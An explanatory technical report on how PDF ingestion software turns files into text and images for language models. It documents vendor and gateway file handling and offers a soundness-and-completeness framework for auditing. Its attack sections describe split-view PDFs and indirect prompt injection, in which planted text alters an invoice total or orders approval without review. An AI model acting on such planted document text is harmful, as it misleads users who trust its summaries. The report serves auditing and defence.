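# From PDF to language model: the software in between, how it changes what the model reads, and how to test it

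## How a PDF becomes something a language model can read

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is a file format for documents that should look the same on every screen and printer. Adobe developed it in the 1990s from PostScript, a language for driving laser printers (Allison, 2022, *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF) and Some Challenges*). In 2007 Adobe passed the format to the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes the specification as ISO 32000. The current edition, from 2020, is available free through the PDF Association's *PDF Specification Archive*.

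People now give PDFs to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and ask for summaries, answers or a review. The models take in text and, in many products, images, but not PDF files, so other software has to open the file and convert it first. Together, this software is called the *ingestion stack*. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 16 PDF tools and seven commercial model services, and they point out that users do not ordinarily see what the ingestion stack produces. Users check the page on the screen, while the model works from the converted version, which usually, but not always, matches the page.

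### Two lookups for every character

A PDF page holds a content stream, a list of drawing instructions, rather than lines of text like those in a word processor's file. These instructions include selecting a font, moving to a position and painting characters. The painting instruction contains character codes, numbers that identify entries in the font. The *renderer*, the software that draws the page for a person, looks up the glyph (the drawn shape) for each code and paints it. This doesn't require information about which letter the shape represents.

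Allison shows this with a one-page file that displays the words "Hello World!". To draw the "H", the content stream opens a text object, sets the position and scale, selects a font, paints the code for "!" and closes the object. The font stores the shape of an H under that code. The file is still correct, because PDF is designed to reproduce exact appearance and any number can index a shape.

To search the file for "Hello", software has to recover characters as well as shapes. The 2008 edition of the standard, in its clause *Extraction of Text Content*, lists searching, indexing and exporting to other formats as the reasons for this. Screen readers and other accessibility tools also rely on it, and so does copying and pasting. The *extractor*, the software that recovers text from the file's internal data, looks up each code's character in Unicode, the universal numbering of characters. In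 Allison's file, a table attached to the font maps hexadecimal 21, the code for "!", to hexadecimal 48, Unicode's number for "H".

Both lookups start from the same code but are otherwise independent. Liu and Ming stress that the font's table can map a code to any Unicode string, whatever shape the font draws for it, and that ISO 32000 does not require the two results to agree. They do not regard this as a defect in the standard, which is older than language models and serves its original uses well. That seems fair, because enforcing agreement would require software to recognise every drawn shape, and a text path exists partly to avoid that work. But the lack of such a requirement makes possible a *split-view PDF*, a file whose extracted text has a different meaning from its visible page. Liu and Ming catalogue 25 reproducible mechanisms of this kind, which they call extraction gaps.

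### Three steps from code to character

An extractor has up to three places to look for the character behind a code, and it tries them in order.

1. **The ToUnicode table.** This is the table in Allison's example. If the font has one, the extractor uses it and looks no further. One code can stand for several characters: in the standard's own example, a single code for the joined letters "ff" maps to two separate f's. The table is often missing, and the PDF Association's *Text*, a page of corrections to the 2020 edition, lists it as optional for composite fonts, the type that handles very large character sets.
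2. **The encoding and the glyph names.** In a simple font, where each code takes one byte, the encoding turns the code into a glyph name, and the extractor looks that name up in a published list to get the Unicode character. Composite fonts follow a separate branch. The extractor converts the code into a character identifier, a number within a known collection such as Adobe's Japanese set, and then uses that collection's published table to reach Unicode.
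3. **The raw code.** If neither source gives an answer, then in Liu and Ming's account the extractor treats the code itself as a Unicode number. Take the table out of Allison's file, and an extractor that reached this step would return "!" where the page shows "H".

The second step depends on names that the file's creator supplied. In a Type 3 font, which defines each glyph with ordinary PDF drawing instructions, the shapes have names and a separate encoding maps codes to those names. The lookup doesn't check that the shape named "A" looks like an A. Sometimes a glyph has no useful name or identifier. The standard describes a composite font whose codes are only positions in the font file, and says that without a ToUnicode table "no information would be available about what the glyphs mean".

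Liu and Ming's third step, using the raw code, is more specific than the 2008 standard. Under the standard, there is no way to determine what the code represents at that point, and the software may choose a character code of its own. For example, according to the manual for DynaPDF, a commercial PDF library, when the ToUnicode table is missing, the library converts text in symbol fonts with code page 1252, a Windows character set for Western European languages. Two extractors can therefore follow the standard and return different text from the same file. Widely used libraries such as pypdf, Poppler and PDFium each implement these fallbacks separately, and Liu and Ming consider differences between implementations the main source of the gaps they found.

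This can happen without an attacker. Allison describes a 2002 workshop paper by Ogura and Yamada that looks normal on screen, but its text comes out as junk when copied from Adobe's reader or extracted with pdftotext, a command-line tool common in search systems. The file lacks the mappings from codes to Unicode. A language model that received this text would be unable to use it, while the person who uploaded the paper would see no problem.

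The creator of a PDF can also bypass all three steps by attaching replacement text, called ActualText, to part of a page. It is normally used to give accessibility tools something sensible to read. Extractors that support ActualText return the replacement and ignore the codes underneath, while others return the text from the codes.

Even when every code maps to the correct character, the extractor still has to reconstruct the text. A PDF stores text in separate runs, each with its own coordinates, and the runs may be in any order. Some programs that write PDFs leave out the spaces between words and move the drawing position to the right instead. The extractor therefore infers spaces from character widths and line order from positions, and it can get either wrong. Allison gives "H ello world" as an example of a misplaced space.

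### Reading the file or reading the picture

*Optical character recognition* (OCR) software renders the page to an image and recognises letters from the pixels, ignoring the codes and tables. A newer alternative is to give the page image directly to a vision model, meaning a language model that accepts images as input.

According to Allison, words on a PDF page can be electronic text, images (a scanned letter, for example) or vector graphics, where drawing commands trace the outlines of letters without any character codes. A single page can mix all three. OCR can extract text from images and vector graphics, and vision models now can too, although Allison called OCR the only way in 2022.

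| What the page or file contains | Text extraction | OCR or a vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text with correct Unicode mappings | Recovers the characters, though spacing and order may suffer | Reads it, with some risk of misreading |
| Words inside a scan or photograph | Misses them | Reads them if the image is clear enough |
| Letters drawn as vector shapes | Misses them | Reads them |
| Text in the file that the renderer does not visibly paint | Often returns it | Cannot see it |
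| Visible text with wrong Unicode mappings | Returns the wrong characters | Reads the visible shapes |

A PDF can contain hidden text without having been tampered with. Many scanners run OCR as they scan and store the result as invisible text over the page image so that people can select and search the words. An extractor that opens such a file returns the OCR text the scanner stored, including any errors, so the quality depends on the scanner's OCR engine. Locked files can also prevent extraction. Software can't recover text from an encrypted file without the password, and a PDF can also have a permission setting that forbids extraction, which most but not all software respects.

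OCR and vision models take roughly the same input, but OCR produces a transcript that an auditor can compare with the page. A vision model need not produce one, so a misread digit may show up only in the model's answer. Both methods can be manipulated. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions in PDFs, note that font, layout, colour and resolution can all affect what OCR recovers. They also warn that a detector that inspects only embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered pixels, and that one that relies only on OCR may miss content hidden in the file's objects.

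For mixed collections of PDFs, Allison advises combining text extraction with OCR, and suspecting that a file needs OCR when its fonts lack Unicode mappings or when extraction produces very few characters or junk. Combining the two makes sense for quality but complicates security, because an ingestion system that sends the model both a page image and the extracted text still delivers whatever that text contains.

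### An attacker who controls only the file

Liu and Ming assume an attacker who controls only the PDF. The attacker does not choose the user's question and has no access to the model, the service's standing instructions to the model, or the ingestion stack. They also do not need to know which extractor the service runs. A supplier emailing an invoice, a party sending a draft contract, and an academic submitting a manuscript for review are all in this position. The file may reach the model because a user uploads it, or because a company's system indexes outside documents and later retrieves passages from them.

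With that much control, an attacker can try to plant *false content*, so that the model reports a claim the page does not show. Liu and Ming tested this attack with harmless claims. When such an attack works, the model has usually done what the user asked, which was to summarize the document, and its summary accurately reflects the text it received.

The attacker can also try *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in a document or other material the model reads so that the model acts on them without the user asking. Thienpreecha and Subramanian take the term from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, where the person typing the prompt supplies the instruction. Indirect injection can use the same gap between page and text as the previous attack, but it succeeds only if the model also follows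 the instructions. Liu and Ming did not study whether models do, so their results show how often planted text reaches an answer but not how often a planted command would succeed.

The distinction affects which defences work. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in documents, or filter the text for wording that looks like a command. Neither measure protects against an altered price, which contains no command.

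Both ideas appeared in earlier papers. In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues made PDFs whose extracted content differed from their visible content, and used them to target conference reviewer assignment, plagiarism detection and document indexing. According to Liu and Ming, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that text planted in web pages, emails or retrieved documents could steer applications built on language models.

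### Soundness and completeness

Most users assume that the model reads what they see. Liu and Ming make this assumption testable. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and let X(D) be the set of claims the extractor outputs.

- **Soundness:** X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** X(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

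A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the answer to the question or the facts that belong in the summary. If R is the set of claims material to the task, soundness requires X(D) ∩ R ⊆ V(D), and completeness requires V(D) ∩ R ⊆ X(D). Contradictions violate soundness, because an extracted total that differs from the one on the page is a claim the page does not show.

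Suppose a company receives a PDF invoice. The page shows a total of €4,800, a bank account ending in 3317, and a rubber stamp reading "PAID 3 MARCH", which is part of a scanned image. The extractor gets the bank account right but changes the total to €8,400, omits the stamp, and adds a sentence saying that the buyer has accepted a late fee of €250. A clerk then asks the model how much the company still owes.

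The extracted text is unsound because it contradicts the total and adds a fee. It is also incomplete because it omits the stamp. That omission could easily be accidental, since the stamp is a picture and the extractor reads only electronic text. The same text would have been good enough if the clerk had asked only for the last digits of the bank account, because none of the differences affect that answer. If the extra sentence had been an order to approve the invoice without review, it would have been an attempt at indirect prompt injection. An order is not strictly a claim, but it would have reached the model through the same gap between the page and the extracted text.

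This standard is deliberately looser than requiring identical text. Liu and Ming accept that extraction can legitimately differ from rendering, for example by splitting a joined "ff" into two letters. They ask that the ingestion stack decide which differences are acceptable and block the rest.

Liu and Ming apply the same two properties to the model's final output as well as to the extracted text. An error in the text may not reach the output, since the model might leave the false late fee out of its summary. The model might also misread correct text, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the extractor was at fault.

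V(D) can depend on the renderer, because renderers do not always draw the same page. When Liu and Ming tested model services, they checked every document in ten programs that can render PDFs and kept a document only if the planted claim was visible in none of them. Someone auditing a real document also has to choose a renderer, ideally the one its readers use.

X(D) alone cannot establish soundness, because soundness is a relation between two views of one file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian make the same point about hidden instructions, noting that a single string of text cannot express the relationship between what the user sees and what the model gets. A filter that receives only the invoice's extracted text cannot detect that €8,400 is the wrong total.

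## What model vendors say they do with an uploaded file

Developers usually send a PDF to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests to another. The vendors' API manuals are the main public source on what happens to the file before the model receives it. Vendors revise these manuals, so each description below includes the date it applies to.

The manuals describe the API, and a vendor's web chat may use different software. An auditor should treat the two as separate *routes*, or ways of getting a file to a model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, wrote in a guide online on 7 November 2026 that its API offers "the same functionality" as the Kimi assistant for questions about files, but the two could still use different software to open the file.

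OpenAI, Anthropic and Google convert a PDF while handling the request and give the model both text and page images. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu offer file services that turn a document into text before the application calls the model.

### PDFs as text and page images

According to OpenAI's *File inputs* as of 18 November 2026, the API sends a model with vision both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages. This applies to GPT-4o and later models. OpenAI does not explain there what a model without vision receives.

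A setting called "detail" controls the page images. It can be low, high or auto (the default). Auto means high for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones, so changing only the model name in a request may also change how clearly the model sees each page. The setting does not affect the extracted text, so no level keeps hidden text out. OpenAI's manual of 21 May 2026 did not include this setting.

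File handling also depends on the endpoint, the address to which a program sends its request. OpenAI's Responses API accepts many file types, but its Chat Completions API accepts only PDFs and does not support the detail setting. An audit should record which API the application uses.

Anthropic's *PDF support*, as of 30 May 2026, describes a similar process. The system converts each page to an image, extracts the page's text and gives the model both. The file must not be password-protected or encrypted. A request can hold up to 32 MB and 600 pages, or 100 pages for models with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Tokens are the small units in which vendors measure and bill a model's input, and the context window is the most a model can take in at once.

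A document can be within the page limit and still be too long. Anthropic estimates 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens per page, so 100 dense pages could produce 300,000 tokens of text before counting images. Anthropic warns that requests with large PDFs can fail before they reach the page limit. For an auditor, a failed request is better than a shortened document, because the user knows that something went wrong.

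### Word files, slides and spreadsheets

OpenAI's API makes page images only for PDFs. From Word documents, slides and plain text files, it extracts only the text and leaves out embedded images and charts. OpenAI advises developers to convert such files to PDF first if the charts matter. A quarterly report can therefore lose its graphs if someone uploads it as a Word file instead of a PDF, even though the two look the same on screen.

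OpenAI's API processes spreadsheets separately. It parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds "model-generated summary and header metadata" so that the answering model can work from a smaller view of the data. A second model therefore processes the file before the answering model responds. OpenAI does not say which model this is, whether the summary covers rows beyond the first 1,000, or whether the answering model receives all the parsed rows.

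Suppose a manager uploads a ledger with 1,400 rows and asks for the total. The API does not parse the last 400 rows, so the model's input is incomplete. The summary can also make the input unsound, because any mistake in it adds a claim that no cell of the ledger contains. A planted instruction in a cell might also influence the summary before the answering model sees anything, though OpenAI gives too little detail to judge how likely that is. For sums and other calculations, OpenAI directs developers to a different tool, Hosted Shell.

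OpenAI treats CSV files as spreadsheets, although they are plain text with commas between the values. Its usual rule for text would apply to the same rows saved as a .txt file, so renaming a file could change what the model receives.

### What Google means by "native vision"

Google's *Document understanding*, the guide for its Gemini API, begins by saying that Gemini models process PDFs "using native vision" (as of 15 October 2026). Near the end, it adds that for Gemini 3 models, Google also extracts the text "natively embedded in the PDF" and provides it to the model, so text hidden from view could still reach the model. "Native vision" therefore seems to mean only that the model can read a picture of the page.

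A setting called media resolution controls the amount of image detail. Google's *Media resolution*, as of 30 October 2026, lists token budgets for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. A PDF gets 280 tokens at low resolution, 560 at medium and 1,120 at high, each marked "+ Native Text". The default entry is 560 tokens, without that label.

Google does not label these numbers "per page", but they almost certainly are, since 560 tokens could not cover a long document. The default entry does not mention native text. Google may leave that text out by default, but the table is more likely abbreviated, because *Document understanding* describes native text as included, with no exception for the default. This is still worth testing, because many developers will never change the default.

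Google also gives conflicting figures. *Document understanding* still lists 258 tokens per page, less than half the current default. That number is probably left over from earlier models, since Google says the default token count differs significantly between Gemini 3 and 4 and the models before them. Google Cloud's guide of the same name, for developers who use Gemini through that platform, listed the newer budgets on 14 October 2026 but did not mention native text.

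Anthropic's billing provides a small clue about hidden text because Anthropic charges for the text it extracts. An unusually high token count for a short letter is a reason to look more closely at the file. Google reports the tokens from page images under the heading "IMAGE" and does not charge for native text, so a large amount of hidden text would not raise the bill.

Google Cloud advises developers to use PDFs with real text instead of scans where they can, especially for contracts and other text-heavy documents. If a scan has no stored text, the model receives only the image. Google does not explain whether it treats a scanner's invisible OCR text as native text, or whether the model should use the image or the OCR text if the scanner misread a number. It warns that models may make up content when they interpret handwriting.

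The Gemini API accepts PDFs of up to 50 MB or 1,000 pages, and it treats other types of document as plain text, without charts or formatting. On Google Cloud, a document fetched from a public web address can't exceed 15 MB. The Google Cloud console, the website where developers can try prompts by hand, cuts off any input that exceeds the token limit. A user who overlooks the token count on the screen could get a summary that sounds complete but covers only part of a contract.

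### File services that produce text first

Moonshot separates extraction from the call to the model. If the company with the disputed invoice from the previous section used Kimi, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Upload.** The company's program sends the invoice to Moonshot's file service and marks its purpose as "file-extract". In Moonshot AI's *Upload File*, as of 25 October 2026, the service returns a file ID and a processing status.
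2. **Extraction.** Moonshot's software converts the document to text. The program that uploaded the file does not choose the parser.
3. **Retrieval.** The program uses the file ID to request the result. Moonshot AI's *Get File Content*, as of 22 November 2026, describes the format as Markdown, which is text with simple symbols for headings, bold type, lists and tables. The output may also contain empty comment blocks, which the program can safely remove.
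4. **Storage.** The program can save the text on the company's own computers. Moonshot AI notes that it need not upload and extract the file again for later questions.
5. **Prompt.** The program places the text in a system message, the part of a request that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. Moonshot repeats that the text must go there and not the file ID.
6. **Question.** The clerk's question about the amount owed follows in a separate user message, and the program calls the model.

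The third step is useful to an auditor because the extracted text is available before the model uses it. The company could compare the text with the invoice, find €8,400 where the page shows €4,800, and stop. It could also keep the text as evidence of exactly what the model received. With the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, the conversion happens inside the request. OpenAI has a call for downloading a file's content but lists it as returning binary data, and *File inputs* describes no way to obtain the extracted text.

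Moonshot's chain gives the model only text, so the "PAID 3 MARCH" stamp would reach the model only if the extraction software read the scanned image. Moonshot AI no longer accepts image files for extraction and tells developers to upload them separately for image understanding. It does not explain what happens to a scanned page inside a PDF.

Putting a file's content in a system message is also a security concern. Developers use system messages for rules they want the model to obey, so an outside document placed there may gain authority it should not have. In Moonshot's example with several files, the documents come before the developer's own instructions. Moonshot writes in a comment in the sample code that Kimi "will correctly recognize the file content in these system messages". That may be true for ordinary documents, but Moonshot gives no test results there for documents with planted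 instructions.

Alibaba uses a similar chain for Qwen-Long, a model for very long documents, but keeps the extracted text on its own servers. Alibaba Cloud's *Long context (Qwen-Long)*, as of 30 November 2026, tells the developer to upload a file, wait for parsing and put the file ID in a system message. The model then works from the text associated with that ID. Alibaba bills for the whole text with every call. It recommends putting the model's role in the first system message to keep the model from confusing the role with the document.

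The developer can't inspect this text through the file service. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI compatible file interface*, as of 2 December 2026, lists only upload, query and delete operations. The query returns details such as the file's name, size and status. A status of "processed" means only that the upload is complete, so a model call made too early may return an error because parsing is still in progress.

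With Qwen-Long, a developer can avoid the hidden text by extracting the document with other software and passing the result directly as plain text, up to 1 million tokens. The auditor then has a record of the input, but the developer has to choose and maintain the extractor. For Qwen-Doc-Turbo, a model for extracting data from documents, developers who supply a file's web address can choose "auto", "text_only" or "text_and_images". Alibaba's tool for building agents has an option called Pre-parse Files that extracts the content first, and Alibaba Cloud warns that it automatically truncates anything over the limit.

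Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, returns the extracted text as Moonshot does. Its sample code uploads a file for extraction and then requests the content. The instructions include a version number from July 2025, so they are no older than that. Zhipu also has a separate parsing service that lets the caller choose between parsers called lite, expert and prime. Lite accepts PDFs, Office files, images and several text formats, while expert accepts only PDFs. The caller can collect the output later as plain text or a download link, according to Zhipu AI's *解析结果* ("Parsing result"). Zhipu discloses more than the other vendors by naming its parsers, but the names are not version numbers, and the software behind them could change while the names stay the same.

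| Service | Text sent to the model | Images sent to the model | Size and page limits | Can the user retrieve the extracted text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, PDF input | Yes | Yes, for models with vision | Under 50 MB for all files in a request; no page limit stated | No method described |
| Anthropic, PDF input | Yes | Yes | 32 MB per request; 600 pages, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window | No method described |
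| Google, Gemini API | Yes for Gemini 3, though the default entry is ambiguous | Yes | 50 MB or 1,000 pages | No method described |
| Moonshot AI, file extraction | Yes, when the application adds it to the prompt | No | 10 GiB of storage per organisation by default | Yes, as Markdown |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen-Long | Yes, through a file ID | None described | 150 MB per file, or 20 MB for images; 100 files per request | No |
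| Zhipu AI, file extraction | Yes, when the application adds it to the prompt | No | 50 MB per file, or 5 MB for images; 100 files in total | Yes |

### What the documentation leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba do not name the parser or its version in these manuals. This matters most when the user can't retrieve the extracted text. Extractors can produce different text from the same PDF, so an auditor who knows only that "the API extracts text" can't tell what text the model received. An auditor who knew the parser and version could run the same software on a suspicious invoice and inspect the output. Otherwise, they have to infer the extracted text from the model's answers.

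Sample code is weak evidence of how a vendor processes uploaded files. Anthropic's examples import pypdf, but only to create a blank page on the developer's own computer, so the import is no evidence that Anthropic's servers use pypdf to read uploaded files.

The same five vendors don't mention any filter that removes invisible text or checks the extracted text against the page image, so an auditor should not assume that one exists. An undisclosed filter could also cause problems, for example by removing the invisible OCR layer from a legitimate scan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send text and images together but don't give a rule for cases where the two disagree. Quite possibly there is no rule, and the version reported depends on the model. In that case, a new model could change the answer even if the parser stayed the same.

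Vendors' documentation also omits fallback rules, which determine what the service does when it can't process a file normally. If a page fails to render or an extractor returns almost nothing, the service could reject the file, try OCR or continue with whatever it has. Anthropic does document one fallback outside its own API. One of Amazon Bedrock's interfaces sends Claude only the text of a PDF unless the developer turns on citations. Anthropic lists this as a likely reason when Claude can't see a PDF's charts, which suggests that developers may receive an ordinary answer and no warning.

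Rendering resolution matters more for small print or an engineering drawing than for an ordinary letter. Google, which gives the most detail about resolution, says it shrinks large pages to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768 by 768. But a PDF page has a physical size and no fixed number of pixels, so readers can't tell from these limits how finely the software first draws it. OpenAI offers a choice of detail levels, but *File inputs* doesn't give their pixel sizes.

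None of the five vendors promises in these manuals to announce changes to its file handling. A test result therefore applies to the day of the test, even if the model name stays the same. Files uploaded to Alibaba do not expire, and Alibaba does not explain whether an old file ID keeps the text from the original parsing or whether the service parses the file again after an update.

An auditor can reduce some of this uncertainty by recording the date, route, endpoint, model name and image settings for every test, and keeping a copy of the current manual. Sending the file itself also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a web address instead, but the file at that address could change after the auditor has checked it.

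## The layers that other companies add along the way

Many applications reach a model through other companies' software. A business may use Claude on Amazon's servers, send requests through a gateway that serves many vendors' models, or have a parsing service turn its PDFs into text first. If one of these layers opens the PDF, the model vendor's manual may no longer describe what the model receives. It therefore helps to find out which company's software converts the PDF into text or images. That software determines what the model can read, because every later layer receives only the converted version.

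### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from Anthropic and other companies through its Bedrock service. Bedrock's Converse interface uses one request format for many of these models. A developer can attach a document to a message, and AWS's *DocumentBlock* lists PDF, Word, Excel, CSV, HTML, Markdown and plain text as supported formats.

As of 30 May 2026, Anthropic described two modes for PDFs sent through Converse. The original mode, Converse Document Chat, gives Claude only basic extracted text. The newer one, Claude PDF Chat, gives it the text and an image of each page, as Anthropic's own API does. According to Anthropic, a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens in the text-only mode and about 7,000 in the visual mode.

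Converse uses the visual mode only if the developer turns on citations, a feature that makes Claude point to the passages behind its answer. The developer cannot choose the mode directly, and Anthropic does not explain why it depends on citations. AWS may have kept text extraction as the default so that existing applications would not suddenly cost more.

The token figures can help an auditor work out which mode a request used. If both modes extract the same text, the three page images account for the other 6,000 tokens, or about 2,000 each. That leaves only 1,000 tokens of text for three pages, though Anthropic's usual estimate is 1,500 to 3,000 per page. Either the example was a sparse document or the basic extraction leaves something out. For a page with 2,000 tokens of text, the visual mode would double the total, so an extra 2,000 tokens or so per page is a better sign of that mode than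 a sevenfold increase.

A developer who reads only Amazon's documentation could easily miss that analysing a PDF's visual content through Converse depends on citations. AWS's *Citations API and PDF support for Claude models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that customers could analyse charts and other visual content in PDFs and named Converse as one way to do so, but it did not mention this dependency. AWS's *CitationsConfig*, the reference entry for the citations setting, covers only its effect on the answer's citations.

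By 8 November 2026, Anthropic had removed the description of the two modes and their token figures from *PDF support*. (It had also raised the request limit on its own API from 32 MB to 128 MB.) The warning about citations was still in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, in an edition that mentions Claude Opus 5.5 and so dates from late September 2026 or later. The behaviour has probably not changed. A developer can check by sending the same PDF with citations on and off, asking about a detail that appears only in a picture, and comparing the answers and token counts.

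Converse also has tighter size limits than Anthropic's API. AWS allows at most five documents, each up to 4.5 MB, and requires text alongside them. Anthropic would accept a 20 MB scanned contract directly, but it has to be compressed or split for Converse, and the software that does this becomes another part of the ingestion stack.

"Claude on AWS" is too vague a description for an audit record, because there are three ways to reach Claude through AWS. The host name in the application's requests shows which one it uses, and Anthropic lists all three:

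- **bedrock-runtime** serves Converse and an older-style interface, InvokeModel. Anthropic recommends InvokeModel to developers who want visual PDF analysis without citations.
- **bedrock-mantle** accepts requests in the format of Anthropic's own API. It supports citations, but Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* excludes web addresses as document sources and Anthropic's service for storing files, so the developer has to send the PDF itself.
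- **aws-external-anthropic** leads to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for.

The last of these probably processes PDFs the same way Anthropic's direct API does, since Anthropic runs it and it typically gets new features on the same day.

### OpenAI models on Azure

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. Its request format and description of PDF handling closely follow OpenAI's. Microsoft explains that the model's context includes the extracted text and an image of each page, and that only models with vision accept PDFs. Files in a request can total up to 50 MB. Microsoft's instructions for PDF input do not mention OpenAI's setting for the detail of page images or any way to retrieve the extracted text.

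The two companies may run different software even though their manuals are similar. In Liu and Ming's tests, covered in a later section, GPT-5.4 was exposed to fewer extraction gaps on Azure than through OpenAI's API, so the processing probably differs somewhere.

Alabdullah (2025) sent GPT-4.1 a PDF of about 20 pages and no separate images. According to an error message shared on Microsoft's support forum, Azure rejected the request because it contained 20 images and the maximum was 10. Azure had probably turned each page into an image and counted them all.

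A Microsoft moderator replied that the product team had successfully tested a 160-page text-only PDF, and attributed the error to image-only PDFs. If Azure made an image of every page, the 160-page file should have exceeded the limit too. Perhaps Azure handled scans and text pages differently in 2025, or the limit varied between deployments. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to test Azure with both a scan and an ordinary text PDF.

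### OpenRouter: forwarding the file or parsing it

OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many vendors' models. According to OpenRouter's *PDF Inputs*, developers can send PDFs to any model on the service, including models that cannot accept files. If the model's provider accepts PDFs, OpenRouter forwards the file. Otherwise, it parses the file and sends the result to the model.

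Developers can also choose how this happens. OpenRouter offers three "engines":

| Engine | Who opens the PDF | What the model can receive | Charge for the engine | Does the developer get the parsed content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| native | The model's provider | Whatever the provider's ingestion stack produces | None beyond the model's input tokens | No |
| cloudflare-ai | Workers AI, a service of the network company Cloudflare | Text in Markdown | None | Yes |
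| mistral-ocr | The French AI company Mistral | Text and up to 8 images | A fee per 1,000 pages | Yes |

If a request does not name an engine, OpenRouter tries native handling first and then falls back to a default parser. The Markdown edition of *PDF Inputs* has an unfilled placeholder where that parser's name should be. Naming the engine in every request avoids this uncertainty and prevents a switch to another model from silently changing the parser. The parser's version can still change, however, and OpenRouter has already replaced one engine with another under an old name.

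With native handling, the provider that opens the PDF may not be the company that made the model. OpenRouter's sample response, for instance, lists DeepInfra, a hosting company, as the provider of Google's Gemma 3. Because the response includes the provider's name, an application can record it for each request.

PDFs can lose images when OpenRouter processes them with the Mistral engine. OpenRouter asks Mistral for at most eight images per PDF and forwards at most eight per request, because some providers reject more. If a developer attaches two reports with six charts each, Mistral can return all twelve charts, but OpenRouter forwards only eight. The model still receives the full text of both reports, so it can discuss a chart's caption without having the chart. OpenRouter does not explain which images it keeps.

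If the model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter removes them and forwards only the text. OCR may recover the words and numbers printed on a chart, but the model doesn't receive the heights of the bars or the shape of a line unless the text describes them.

The choice of engine also determines which companies receive the document. OpenRouter uses its own Mistral account for OCR, even when customers have supplied their own keys for model providers. If a company has negotiated terms with Mistral, such as limits on how long Mistral may keep its data, those terms may not cover files sent through OpenRouter. When a request contains a web address instead of a file, OpenRouter passes the address to Mistral, which fetches the document. For the other engines, OpenRouter fetches it.

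OpenRouter's parsing engines return the parsed text and images to the developer as "annotations" attached to the answer, which gives an auditor something the direct APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic do not. OpenRouter returns these annotations even if every model provider fails after parsing succeeds. With native handling, it returns no annotations because it has not parsed the file.

Annotations are not always an exact record of what the model received. OpenRouter removes images for text-only models, but it does not specify whether it also removes them from the annotations. A chart could therefore appear in the developer's copy even though the model never received it.

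Developers can save time and OCR fees by sending annotations back with later questions, which avoids parsing the PDF again. OpenRouter then uses the saved content even when the request also includes the original file, so anyone who can edit the saved annotations may be able to change what the model reads without touching the PDF. OpenRouter identifies each parsed file by a hash, a short fingerprint of its content, but does not describe any check that the returned text still matches it. An application should store annotations on its own server and not accept them from a user's browser.

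### Parsing services and application frameworks

An application can also convert the PDF before it contacts a model vendor or gateway. Some parsers, such as LlamaIndex's LlamaParse and Mistral's OCR, are online services. Developers can also call Mistral's OCR directly instead of through OpenRouter, which lets them set the limit on images themselves. Docling is an open-source converter that developers can run on their own computers. Unstructured is available both as a program and as an online service.

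These tools do more than the basic extractors that follow a PDF's codes and tables. Liu and Ming describe Docling and Unstructured as hybrid converters, which can also render the page and read it with OCR or a vision model. Tools designed for language models, such as LlamaParse, often add processing to an ordinary extractor. You therefore can't tell from a product's name alone how it read a file. Liu and Ming ran Docling in text mode and Unstructured in its "fast" mode, and other modes could return different output from the same page.

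All these tools take a PDF and return text, sometimes with images or layout information. As with Moonshot's file service, the application can check this output before it calls the model. With an online service, the parsing company receives the whole document and can update its software at any time. Running the parser locally keeps the document in-house and lets the developer choose the version, but it makes the developer responsible for fixing security flaws in the parser.

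Frameworks add a different kind of layer. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models, offers several PDF loaders, small components that each call a different parser and pass its text to the application. Changing the loader may take only a line or two of code.

Liu and Ming gave seven of these loaders a page that displays "ABC" in a font with no ToUnicode table and with glyph names in a misleading order.

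| LangChain loader | Text returned for a page showing "ABC" |
|---|---|
| PyPDFium2, PDFMiner, Unstructured (fast mode) | ABC |
| PyMuPDF | CAB |
| PyPDF, Docling (text mode) | The glyphs' internal names, in the wrong order |
| OpenDataLoader | Nothing |

The page was an artificial test, and the loaders would differ less on most ordinary documents. But the results show that an auditor who knows only that an application uses LangChain knows almost nothing about how it reads PDFs. The record should include the loader, its mode and the version of the underlying parser. Two loaders can also share a parser. Liu and Ming left out an eighth loader, PDFPlumberLoader, because it is built on PDFMiner, so comparing its output with the PDFMiner loader's would be a poor way to check a suspicious file.

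LangChain applications can skip the loader, attach the document to the request, and leave the reading to the model's host. For Bedrock, the developer can specify the document in Bedrock's own format or in LangChain's standard one, and citations work only if the developer enables them on that document. If the application calls Converse underneath and citations are off, the model would also not receive the page images, and someone looking only at the LangChain code would have little reason to suspect it.

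### Desktop applications

Ollama and LM Studio are programs for running language models on a personal computer. Both let the user add a PDF to a conversation, and both parse the file themselves before any text reaches the model. If the model also runs on that computer, no outside company needs to receive the file, which is an advantage for confidential documents.

Running the model locally does not make the extracted text more reliable. Liu and Ming examined the input that each program prepared for its model and found attacker-controlled text there about as often as it had passed through the commercial APIs. No cloud service had filtered the text, although cloud filters are also incomplete.

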